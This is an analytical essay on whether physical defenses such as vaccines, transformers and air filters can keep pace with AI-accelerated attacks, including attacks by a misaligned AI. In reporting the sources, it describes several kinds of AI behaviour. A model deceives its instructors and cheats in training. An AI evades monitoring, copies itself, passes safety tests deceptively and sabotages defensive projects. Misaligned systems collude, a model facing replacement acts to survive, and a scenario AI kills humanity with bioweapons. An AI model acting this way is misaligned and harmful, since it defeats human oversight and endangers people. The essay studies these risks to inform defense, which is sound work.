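# Physical defenses, software patches and the risk from misaligned AI: how long each takes

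## How the speed of a defense is measured

Some defenses take much longer to put in place than others. A software company can often fix a flaw in its program within days, but building a large power transformer or a chip factory, or developing and testing a vaccine, can take months or years.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A common hope is that defenders will use capable AI of their own to find and repair weaknesses as fast as a hostile system can exploit them. This is most plausible for work that consists of thinking. If AI makes the analysis of an attack a hundred times faster but does not speed up the delivery of heavy equipment, defenders may gain an advantage only in the analysis.

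### Thinking stages and physical stages

The defense cycle is the time from noticing a weakness or an attack to having a working remedy in place wherever people need it. It usually has six stages: detect, diagnose, design, test, produce and deploy. Diagnosis and design are thinking stages, which also include paperwork. Production and deployment are physical stages, which consist of making, moving and installing things. Detection can involve thinking, such as reading computer logs, or physical work, such as collecting blood samples. Testing is mostly physical, because somebody has to run the machine or wait for the patient's immune response. For software, these stages are physical only in a loose sense, because copies cost nothing to make. But a fix still has to run on test machines, and operators have to find a time to restart the systems that use it.

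AI already shortens some thinking stages. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated an incident involving many thousands of automated actions and reported that language models had cut the time needed to reconstruct events from days to hours. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which discusses the case, cautions that nobody has a comparable human-paced baseline or a common measure of the speed of attack and defense.

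Suppose that AI makes the thinking stages *s* times faster and leaves the physical stages alone. The total time is then

T = physical time + (thinking time / *s*)

The figures in the following table are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| | Software fix | Equipment order |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 20 days | 90 days |
| Physical time | 30 days | 810 days |
| Total without AI | 50 days | 900 days |
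| Total with *s* = 100 | about 30 days | about 811 days |

The equipment order takes 18 times as long as the software fix without AI, and about 27 times as long with it. Raising *s* further barely reduces T, because T can never fall below the physical time. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's Law, after a 1967 argument about machines with many processors. As *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) states it, if a share *p* of a job can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole job can never go more than 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. Thinking makes up 40% of the invented software fix, so its limit is about 1.67 times, compared with 1.11 for the equipment order. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to hardware design. A tool that makes a fifth of the project go 20 times faster speeds up the whole project only 1.235 times.

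The ratio rose from 18 to 27 even though both cycles became shorter and the gap between them narrowed from 850 days to about 781. Physical defense became slower only relative to software defense, and that alone harms nobody. The harm comes if attackers speed up more than physical defense does.

The formula also treats all physical time as fixed, but some of it can be shortened. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide physical work into a part that robots and automated laboratories can speed up and a part that biology fixes, such as the time cells take to grow. Their hypothetical 36-month project has 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of laboratory work that can be sped up and 3 months of biological waiting. Speeding up only the cognitive work 100-fold shortens the project to 12.2 months.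 Speeding up the laboratory work 25-fold as well shortens it to 3.6 months, and the share spent on biological waiting rises from about 8% to 83%.

AI may therefore help a slow defense most by shortening its physical stages. If better factories halved the 810 physical days in the invented equipment order, the total would fall to about 406 days. Faster thinking alone could not save as much time. It is unclear whether such gains are realistic. Hebenstreit and colleagues took their factors of 100 and 25 from the upper range of published results, often on narrow tasks, and asked eight senior biomedical researchers about them. Seven thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high.

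Counting paperwork as thinking, as we do here, overstates how much AI can speed it up, because much of its duration is waiting for people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review in a round. A language model could save most of those six hours without shortening the 17 weeks much. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, describes the same problem for defenders, who face AI-equipped adversaries while procurement cycles, institutional approvals and cautious organizational cultures hold them back. An emergency can remove some of these delays, so *s* for paperwork depends on institutions at least as much as on the quality of the AI.

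Adding up the durations of the stages gives the total time only if the stages happen one after another. Defenders who start production before the tests are finished can shorten the cycle without speeding up any single stage, but some of their work is wasted if the tests fail.

### The exposure window

The length of a defense cycle does not tell us how long anyone is in danger. For that we need the exposure window: the period in which an attack is possible and the defense against it is not yet in place. Suppose the attacker begins preparing on day *a* and needs *A* days, while the defenders begin on day *d* and need *D* days. Then

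exposure window = (*d* + *D*) − (*a* + *A*)

and if the result is zero or less, there is no window at all.

In the invented equipment order, if an attacker needs 100 days and both sides begin on the same day, the window lasts 800 days. If the defenders use AI in the thinking stages and the attacker gets no faster, it lasts about 711 days. If the defenders begin 800 days before the attacker, there is no window, even without AI. For slow defenses, the starting date can therefore matter far more than the speed of the work. But to start early, defenders must know what they will have to defend against.

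*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises a worry about the systems behind strategic deterrence, which generally take a very long time to modify. If AI speeds up science and technology appreciably, an adversary might find new ways to defeat such a system faster than its owners can change it. The system would then have a new weakness before its owners had fixed the last one.

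When weaknesses keep arriving like this, a queue is a better model than a single race. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats software flaws as a backlog. Each flaw leaves the backlog when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it, whichever happens first. In the paper's illustration, five flaws arrive per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. If AI quadruples the rates of flaw arrival, attack and patching, the backlog stays the same size, but successful exploits rise to 8.24 per unit of time. If only the defenders lack AI, successful exploits rise to 13.23.

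Attackers exploit about 41% of flaws both before AI and after AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally. The damage still quadruples, on the assumption that AI makes new flaws turn up four times as fast. That assumption is reasonable for software but much less so for a power grid, whose equipment changes slowly. When only attackers have AI, they exploit about two thirds of flaws.

### Preventing, limiting and repairing

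People sometimes disagree about how fast a defense is because they are timing different things. Preventing an attack, limiting it while it unfolds and repairing the damage afterwards can take very different amounts of time, even within one industry. On an electricity grid, automatic switches can cut off a failing line in a fraction of a second, but replacing a large transformer destroyed by the failure can take years.

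Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) draw much the same distinction in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They sort society's responses to harmful AI into avoidance, defense and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defense reduces the initial harm if the use occurs anyway, and remedy reduces the consequences of that harm. Their examples for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure include better intrusion detection, AI-enhanced cyber defense, and spare capacity with plans for rapid repair.

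For incidents involving misaligned AI, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the work after an incident begins into detection, verification, response and recovery. During response, operators must first contain the system, then remove the threat before they relax the containment. Only recovery counts as repair time. Operators can shut a system down in minutes and still need years to repair the damage, so quoting either figure alone would be misleading.

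A countermeasure is anything that prevents or limits the harm of an attack, such as a vaccine, a respirator, a spare transformer or a patch. A faster countermeasure can also cover for a slower one. If a vaccine will take months, stockpiled respirators may keep people safe until it is ready, and they take only as long as is needed to hand them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says response and resilience are necessary particularly where prevention is difficult, though it acknowledges that preparing for unknown incidents is hard.

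### Cost, speed and layers of defense

Writers on security more often compare attack and defense by cost than by time. The offense-defense balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing or withstanding it. The idea comes from the study of war. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory relative to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1 and favors the defender.

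No single number covers a whole field. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, points out that the offense-defense ratio changes with the attacker, the target, the goal and the amount both sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, note that half a border wall protects much less than half as well as a whole one, because attackers can walk around it. In their models of invasions and of certain cyberattacks, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker at first, then helps the defender once the gaps in the defense have closed. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one, and concluded that AI would favor offense in some parts of the field and defense in others.

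A cost ratio also leaves out time. A cheap defense that arrives two years late does nothing for those two years. A separate paper by Lohn, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), calculates how much extra defense makes up for a lack of speed. Lohn considers a computer network behind *n* layers of defense, such as passwords, firewalls and intrusion alarms. No layer has to hold, because each one delays the attacker, and the defenders may notice and remove the intruder during that delay.

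Write τ for the time the attacker needs to get through one layer, and λ for the rate at which defenders detect an attacker at work there, so that detection takes 1/λ on average. Lohn calls the product λτ the "defensive speed advantage". It is simply the attacker's time per layer divided by the defenders' average detection time. At a value of 1 the two are equal, and above 1 the defenders are faster. The chance that an attacker slips through one layer unnoticed is e^(−λτ), and the chance of slipping through all of them is

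e^(−λτ*n*)

The risk depends on the speed advantage multiplied by the number of layers, so if one halves, the other has to double to keep the risk the same. With λτ = 1 and ten layers, about one attack in 22,000 gets through. If AI makes the attacker twice as fast while detection stays the same, about one in 148 gets through, and the defenders need twenty layers to restore the original risk. If the attacker becomes ten times as fast as it was originally, they need a hundred.

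If both sides speed up equally, λτ doesn't change. The attacker can still fit more attempts into a month, but Lohn finds that a few extra layers can offset this, because each one cuts the success rate of every attempt. At λτ = 1, about 14 extra layers offset a millionfold increase in attempts. Offsetting a loss of relative speed takes far more layers. In the example above, a tenfold loss requires 90 extra layers.

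Defenders can also change τ by slowing the attacker, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of file transfers or locking accounts after failed logins. Halving the attacker's speed has the same effect as detecting the attacker twice as fast. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) used an earlier version of the model and found that defenders can be slower than a single attacker and still succeed if the number of layers exceeds the time to discover and expel the intruder divided by the time to break a layer. Against many attackers at once, however, the number of layers required in that version grows in proportion to the number of attackers, which soon becomes impractical.

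The model is about computer networks, and two of its assumptions fit physical defenses poorly. First, Lohn treats detection as the end of the attack. This is reasonable when an administrator can shut out an intruder, but a health agency does not remove a new pathogen by detecting it. Second, the model assumes the layers are already in place. In a power grid or a hospital system, each extra layer has its own lead time, which is the time between ordering equipment and receiving it, including the wait for a production slot. If defenders learn during an attack that they need twice as many layers, it is too late to order them.

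## The case that the gravest danger lies where defense is slow

The people most worried about slow defenses usually start from biology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, compares biology with computer security in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He regards biology as by far the most worrying area in which people might use AI to cause destruction. Once released, a disease agent spreads by itself, but people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for whole populations. Unless they do so extremely quickly, which rarely happens, much of the damage comes before the response.

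Amodei worries less about cyberattacks because he thinks they are much less likely to kill people on that scale, and because he sees "at least some hope" that defense can keep up with AI-led attacks, or even get ahead of them, if defenders invest enough. Only the second reason concerns speed. The difference in deaths would be a reason to worry more about biology even if vaccines could be delivered as quickly as patches.

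### Why delay costs more when the harm spreads

Suppose an outbreak begins with 10 infected people, the total number of infections doubles every *d* days, and a countermeasure stops the outbreak completely after *R* days. The final number of infections is

10 × 2^(*R*/*d*)

In a hypothetical outbreak that doubles every 5 days, a response that takes 100 days leaves time for 20 doublings, and about 10 million people catch the disease. If the response takes 50 days, about 10,000 do. Halving the delay cuts infections about a thousandfold, whereas halving the time needed to replace a destroyed transformer only halves the number of days without it.

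The formula exaggerates the spread, because real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another. By the same formula, if respirators stretched the doubling time from 5 days to 10, the 100-day response would again limit the outbreak to about 10,000 infections. A slow vaccine is therefore most dangerous when nothing else slows the spread. Amodei wants investment in early detection, air purification, protective equipment and vaccines that developers can adapt quickly, and thinks future technology could shift the balance toward defense. Until it does, he expects most of the protection to come from preventing attacks.

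### Support for the comparison, and doubts about it

In a May 2026 leader, *From cyber-security to biosecurity*, The Economist argued that human biology cannot be fixed as quickly as software, so there may be no "defender's dividend", meaning that AI may not help to forestall the danger it creates. It concluded that governments must limit access to models that might enable bioterrorism until scientists find better ways to make them safe.

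Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI helps attackers much faster than it helps defenders. They write for BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches biosecurity and funds new projects in it. They reason that AI assistance in the laboratory might improve at something like the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the physical infrastructure of biological defense does not grow that way. They still call the problem "highly tractable". They think the necessary defenses are already known and that the field mostly lacks teams to build them before a pandemic starts.

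Some research supports the claim that biology favors the attacker. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes an August 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that attackers currently have the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites only one study for the same conclusion and adds that AI may tilt the balance further. It also warns that research meant to strengthen defenses can help attackers, since the same capabilities often serve both. This is thin support for such an important claim, and nobody has measured the balance in biology the way one might measure a transformer's delivery time.

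Experts disagree more openly about software. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, in which heavy enough spending on both sides favors the defender, give some support to Amodei's hope. Maschmeyer's *Deception and Detection* (2025) goes further and argues that automation already has more to offer cyber defense than offense. On this account, attackers need creative deception, which is difficult for AI models, while defenders need to recognize patterns, which models do very well. The point about deception looks doubtful, because Amodei reports laboratory tests in which Claude deceived the people instructing it, and says AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns of the opposite outcome, because defenders have to protect a vast number of systems while an attacker needs only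 one success, and newer AI may widen the attacker's advantage.

If CNAS is right, software is dangerous too, which weakens the contrast with biology. The argument about biology would still hold, because it doesn't depend on software being safe.

### From human attackers to a misaligned AI

Amodei makes the comparison in a discussion of human misuse, which assumes that AI systems do what people ask. Today, he argues, someone able to release a plague is probably a highly trained scientist with a promising career and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want to. Someone who does want to usually lacks the skill, which AI could supply. In mid-2025, according to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

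This part of the argument does not apply to a misaligned AI, which would have its own goals and expertise and would not need to find a malicious person who lacked only expertise. The objection Amodei takes most seriously does not apply either. He grants that human attackers may hold back because they could infect themselves, would have difficulty choosing their victims and would need months of patient work. An AI cannot catch the disease, and there is little reason to think months of work would deter it.

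A misaligned AI might still have less reason to start a pandemic than a terrorist has. If it seeks power or resources, it may need people to maintain its data centers and power stations, at least until machines can do that work. But Amodei also considers systems that become destructive without seeking power, for example by taking a moral idea to an extreme. He treats misalignment as a real risk but rejects the claim that first principles show it to be inevitable, or even probable. Nobody yet knows how likely a misaligned AI would be to choose this kind of attack.

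The timing does carry over to misaligned AI, because a virus spreads at the same speed whoever released it, and a health agency needs just as long to vaccinate a population. Amodei makes this connection briefly in reply to people who expect many AI systems to keep one another in check, much as humans do. He argues that even a small misaligned fraction could exploit "offense-dominant technologies", so well-behaved systems would not always be able to stop the misaligned ones.

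He also points out that AI companies share many training methods and may depend on a very small number of underlying models. The defenders' AI could therefore go wrong at the same time as the attacker's and for the same reason. Defenders would then lose the faster analysis and design they were counting on when they needed it. An attack by a human terrorist would not normally create this problem.

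Some safeguards also work differently against a misaligned AI than against a person. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with biological weapons and uses classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous output. That training offers little protection if it has failed and the model itself is the attacker. A classifier might still catch the model while it runs on the company's computers, but not a copy running elsewhere. Amodei also wants governments to require checks by companies that make DNA to order. These would work much the same against either kind of attacker, because an AI without a body has to obtain its materials from somebody.

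*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to misaligned AI. It considers whether AI that obeys its operators could defend the world against AI capable of taking over. Its "single domain theorem" holds that if attackers can win in even one domain, and that win is enough for a takeover, strong defenses everywhere else do not help. The essay rates biology as strongly favorable to attackers and cyber conflict as moderately so, but calls these ratings speculative.

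The theorem is true almost by definition. It is harder to show that victory in any one domain would be enough. The essay suggests that creating an extremely deadly biological weapon would plausibly be enough. But an AI could kill a large part of humanity without gaining control of what remains, and if it relied on human workers, it could lose its own means of survival.

A more practical difficulty raised by the essay is that an AI defending on behalf of a company or government has to obey the law, whereas a hostile one can break into computers, steal money and hire people under false pretenses. But defenders have advantages, such as public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. These may matter most in a physical emergency, when someone has to requisition a factory or persuade millions of people to accept a vaccine.

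### The argument as four numbered claims

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. AI speeds up thinking more than it speeds up making.
2. Some harms outrun any physical response.
3. A capable attacker picks the slowest defense.
4. Progress in software security therefore moves the danger without removing it.

Amodei describes powerful AI as working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though it may have to wait for the physical world to respond. An attacker would also have to wait if its plan involved making or moving anything. The gap between the speed of thinking and the speed of making is therefore bad for defenders only if they have more physical work to do than the attacker, or work that takes longer. In biology they probably do, because the attacker has to start an outbreak only once while the defenders have to protect whole populations.

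The claim that some harms happen too fast for any physical response is too strong if it covers defenses already in place, such as respirators stored in a hospital. It is more plausible for countermeasures that people can design only after they have seen the attack, such as a vaccine against a new virus. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is among those who think physical defenses can keep up.

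A rational attacker would choose an attack by its chance of success and what success would bring. The slowness of a defense matters only insofar as it affects these, so it is also a simplification to say that an attacker picks the slowest defense. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack through software has a 50% chance of success and a biological attack has a 40% chance. Better software security then cuts the 50% to 5%. An attacker who can use only software loses nine tenths of its chance, but one who can use either, and who wants only the best chance of success, switches to biology and still has a 40% chance, which further improvements in software security would not reduce.

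The switch could even increase the expected harm, from 0.5 to 4 units if a successful biological attack does ten times as much harm. This happens only because the attacker cares about its chance of success and not about the amount of harm. An attacker that wanted to do as much harm as possible would have chosen biology from the start, so better software security would have made no difference.

However, a misaligned AI would reach most other targets through software. It begins inside a computer and may need to escape monitoring, copy itself or steal money before it can do anything physical. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* includes a fictional example in which an AI passes its safety tests, secretly spreads copies of itself and gains access to warehouse control systems. Cybersecurity tools and wider monitoring then detect the pattern, and human operators contain the system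 before it can do much more. The story isn't evidence that such defenses would work, but it shows how software security can prevent some physical attacks by stopping them early. That makes the fourth claim weaker for a misaligned AI than for a terrorist who already has a laboratory.

Each of the four claims depends on a question that evidence can help to answer.

| Claim | Question that tests it |
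|---|---|
| AI speeds up thinking more than making | How long do transformers, chip factories and vaccines take, and how much of that time is physical? |
| Some harms outrun any physical response | Can defenders have slow countermeasures ready before an attack? |
| A capable attacker picks the slowest defense | Do the same physical delays hold up the attacker? |
| Software security moves the danger without removing it | How quickly do software fixes reach the machines that need them? |

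If fixes arrive slowly, as they often do in industrial plants, much of the danger has not yet moved away from software at all.

### Learning from the first attack

Engineers usually make a technology safer by letting people use it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and AI developers do the same. Amodei describes how Claude cheated in training after Anthropic had told it not to, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating in those exercises was welcome because it would help researchers understand them. The behavior did little harm because it appeared in training, and Anthropic had time to try a remedy.

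Amodei wants to extend this kind of learning to AI in general use. Companies would monitor their models and publish the problems they find, while governments would begin with transparency laws and add stricter rules as evidence of danger grew. This policy works best if the first serious incidents are survivable and leave time to act on what they reveal. The Economist doubts that this will be the case in biology, warning in an editorial that humanity has "no room to learn from mistakes" if one engineered virus could kill billions of people.

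Defenders can also learn a lesson too late after a much smaller disaster. The invented equipment order still took about 811 days with the help of AI, so defenders might understand an attack within a week and still face the same weakness for more than two years. If a second attack came in that time, they would know what equipment they needed but would still be waiting for it. After a software attack, by contrast, a patch can protect other users within days if they install it promptly.

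The first serious attempt might fail, although some people argue that a misaligned AI would wait until it was confident of winning, in which case there might be no warning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers earlier and weaker attempts plausible. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that a model facing replacement within months might have to act as soon as it had any chance. A failed attempt could teach developers a great deal about how the model became misaligned and how it avoided detection, which would be useful whatever the next target was. But if the attempt involved only software, it would not show whether a country could distribute respirators in time.

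Defenders can learn that from natural epidemics and emergency exercises, without waiting for an attack, but they do not always act on it. Scharfman and Strahle recall that influenza killed an estimated 50 million people in 1918 and that the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons program for two decades after signing the 1972 treaty against such weapons. Yet the international office that supports the treaty has four staff and an annual budget of $2.2 million.

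## The case that physical defenses can keep up

Buterin makes his case for physical defense in reply to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues published it in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, the United States and China race to deploy misaligned AI systems. These systems gain control of both countries' armies and a fast-growing robot economy, then secretly agree on a common successor, Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds the remaining humans an obstacle to its expansion and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, then sends drones after the survivors.

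Buterin answered three months later in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects superhuman AI to take longer, but accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI acquires enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then.

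The worry that physical defenses will be too slow depends on AI speeding up intellectual work much more than manufacturing. In AI 2027, it speeds up both, and by the end of 2028 the robot economy produces a million new robots a month. If defenders could use factories like these, the time that physical work takes would no longer be a reason to expect them to lose.

But factories and filters are not quite comparable. The scenario's factories go up in special economic zones, where governments have waived the usual rules and an AI plans everything. A filter has to go into a school or an apartment block that people are already using, and somebody has to agree to it. Even in the scenario, institutions outside the zones stay slow. New medicines pass through the US drug regulator faster than ever before, but AI 2027 still calls the pace "excruciatingly slow". So robots might make a billion filters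 long before anyone installed them.

### How much the defenses would slow an outbreak

Buterin would combine several measures. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps would clean the air indoors. Automatic tests would tell people within hours that they were infected, and other sensors would look for genetic sequences that nobody had seen before. Treatments would strengthen the immune system in general, without waiting for a vaccine against a particular germ. As a rough illustration, he suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission 4 times, early warning 3 times and stronger immunity 1.5 times:

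4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case, and dies out if it causes fewer. TechNet-21's *epidemiologic features of measles* gives measles an R0 of 12 to 18, the highest of any infectious disease. Reducing it by a factor of 18 would bring it down to between 0.67 and 1.

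At the top of that range, measles outbreaks would only just stop growing. Buterin puts the combined reduction at "perhaps 10-20x", if not more, and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But after a tenfold reduction, each case of measles would still cause between 1.2 and 1.8 others in a population without immunity, so his claim about measles holds only in the upper part of his range. A disease with an R0 of 3 would die out even if the measures cut transmission only fourfold.

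Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that the measures work independently. They may overlap, because an infected person who stays at home gets no benefit from the filters at work. Suppose that 90 of every 100 infections happen in shared buildings and 10 happen at home. Cleaner air in shared buildings leaves 15 infections there and 10 at home, for a total of 25, which matches Buterin's factor of 4. Warnings that keep infected people away from shared buildings leave about 23 there and 10 at home, which matches his factor of 3. The two together leave about 4 in shared buildings, but still 10 at home. They therefore reduce infections by a factor of 7.2, rather than the 12 that independent effects would give. Stronger immunity raises the factor to 10.8, which is too little to stop measles.

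One measure could also make another more effective. If cleaner air keeps case numbers low, health workers have more time to trace and warn the contacts of each case. Nobody can know the size of either effect until people have used the measures together on a large scale.

Adoption matters even more. *The basic reproduction number (R0) of measles* (2017) notes that the more contagious a disease is, the more people need immunization before it dies out, and the same is true of filters and tests. Suppose that a share *c* of infections would have happened where all three measures are in use, and the rest where none of them is. The fraction of infections that still happen is

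(1 − *c*) + *c*/18

| Share of infections covered (*c*) | Total reduction | New cases per case if R0 = 12 | New cases per case if R0 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 4.1 times | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 6.7 times | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 9.7 times | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 18 times | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Even at the lower estimate for measles, the measures would have to cover about 97% of infections, compared with about 71% for a disease with an R0 of 3. An attacker might well prefer a more contagious disease, so defenders could not count on needing only 71%.

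Partial coverage would still help a great deal, because it slows the outbreak. With an R0 of 18, a single case leads to about 5,800 new cases in the third round of infection if there is no protection, and about 20 if there is 90% coverage. The outbreak would keep growing, but there would be much more time for a vaccine to arrive.

These calculations exclude the people whom the attacker infects directly. In AI 2027 the attack begins in many cities at once, so many people could die even if none of them passed the disease on. Buterin also says that his measures don't cover two of the scenario's weapons, mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules) and mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks neither could produce the sudden, complete victory that the scenario describes.

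### Deterring an attack that might fail

Buterin says that a full biological war against AI would be extremely dangerous for people almost whatever they did. But imperfect defenses can still be useful. If an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already holds a powerful position might decide not to try.

Suppose an AI values its present position at 80 and total control at 100, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. Defenses that lowered that chance from 95% to 70% would therefore deter the AI, even though they would probably fail if it attacked.

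The result depends on what the AI expects to happen if it does nothing. For a model facing replacement, as in Ord's example, the present position may be worth only 20, so a 70% chance of success looks very attractive. Deterrence works best on an AI that is secure and patient. Consensus-1 fits this description because it cares so much about succeeding reliably that it waits unusually long before it attacks. But a patient AI can also use that time to weaken the defenses.

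Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in the real world, but he replies that AI 2027 describes a world with much more advanced technology than today's. This is a good reply to the scenario, but it is less reassuring about an AI that can cause a pandemic before anyone has robots to install the filters.

He had raised the same problem in a 2024 podcast interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He said people could push defensive technology 50 times harder than they did, then asked what to do if only five years remained. In his reply to AI 2027, he still wants to slow the development of superintelligence to leave more time to prepare.

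### Who would build the defenses?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong with his comments. He agrees that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. He also agrees that a friendly superintelligence backed by a technology company could prepare countermeasures quickly enough to foil any particular attack, but he doubts that one would exist.

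In his picture of 2028, the leading AI companies have absorbed their competitors or driven them out of business, and the remaining AI systems in the United States and China are all misaligned. Only these systems can develop Buterin's more advanced defenses. Without refusing to help, they could fund impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that might stop a takeover, and people would disagree about whether the neglect was deliberate.

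Tom Davidson of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks sabotage of this kind would risk discovery. Suppose a company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts find an excellent idea that the AI left out, the company has some evidence of misalignment and can train the AI to stop holding back. That training might even remove the misalignment.

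Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Outside experts could list reforms that would stop OpenAI's leaders from gaining too much unaccountable power, and he doubts that OpenAI is carrying out any of the best ten. Yet few people, he argued, treat this as proof of bad intentions, and those who do can't force a change. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, objected that a company has far more control over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he had imagined leaders who trust it. Davidson doubted that the company would make the effort he had described.

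So the disagreement is largely about whether anyone would check, and checking is much easier for some defenses than for others. Air filtering is the simplest part of Buterin's plan and the hardest to sabotage unnoticed, because engineers already know how to build a filter and can measure whether it removes particles without trusting the AI that designed it. They could not easily tell that an AI had withheld an immune treatment that nobody else knew was possible. If sabotage left only cleaner air, with its fourfold reduction in transmission, measles would still spread quickly, but a disease with an R0 of 3 would not.

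The second-strongest AI might also be too far behind. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin said that if all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth speeds up, the leader pulls further ahead. When capability doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable. When it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month gap would probably be too much, whereas Davidson thinks it matters little if physical rollouts take years. Kokotajlo would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that.

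Having more companies would not guarantee a friendly AI either. Abram Demski, another commenter, points out that even hundreds of companies would train their AI with similar methods and data. Amodei has the same worry. Finnveden adds that several misaligned systems might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why one of them would not report the others to humans for a reward, since courts and contracts make human promises believable. Finnveden favors such deals but doubts that people would offer enough.

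Buterin recognizes part of this problem. His defenses work only if three conditions hold. Local authorities independent of Consensus-1 must run the world's physical security, and he thinks this depends on choices that governments will make over the next few years. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack everyone's defenses immediately, and he expects software developers eventually to find the serious flaws in critical programs before release. Finally, Consensus-1 must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves, so he wants people to have their own AI that warns them of manipulation.

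Kokotajlo answers that in his scenario nobody can build a trustworthy AI to give those warnings. He also thinks the three conditions would prevent only a sudden, total victory. France might protect its power grid and computer networks from a superintelligence and still lose a war against the robot armies of the United States and China.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, had not read Buterin's essay when he joined the discussion. He questioned the expectation that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. Some people have developed delusions while talking to chatbots, and he asked where the AI is that can talk them out of it and why nobody built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down the research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defenses against the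 next pandemic.

This objection applies even if no misaligned AI sabotages anything, because people may neglect the defenses on their own. It is strongest for equipment that is useful only in a disaster. Cleaner air, by contrast, would also prevent colds and influenza, so schools and employers have a reason to pay for it even if they never think about an attack.

### The argument from history

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds little sign that new weapons have repeatedly overwhelmed defenders, as one might expect if defenders usually neglect to prepare. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war varied enormously between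 1400 and 2013 but shows almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker also has to defend something. An invader must hold the land it has taken, and hackers need to protect their own computers.

In a later essay, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, Tabarrok adds an economic reason. If drones costing $10,000 could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any protection that cost less than the ships. The more damage a new weapon could do, the more its potential victims can afford to spend on stopping it. Tabarrok gives the example of long-range rifles, which made presidents much easier to kill until the Secret Service began protecting them with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

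The example also shows the weakness of the argument. John F. Kennedy was riding in an open car when a rifleman killed him in 1963, and the car got its armor and permanent roof only afterward. A country can learn from losing a president, but no one would be left to learn from an attack that killed everyone, so spending on defenses would help only if they were in place beforehand.

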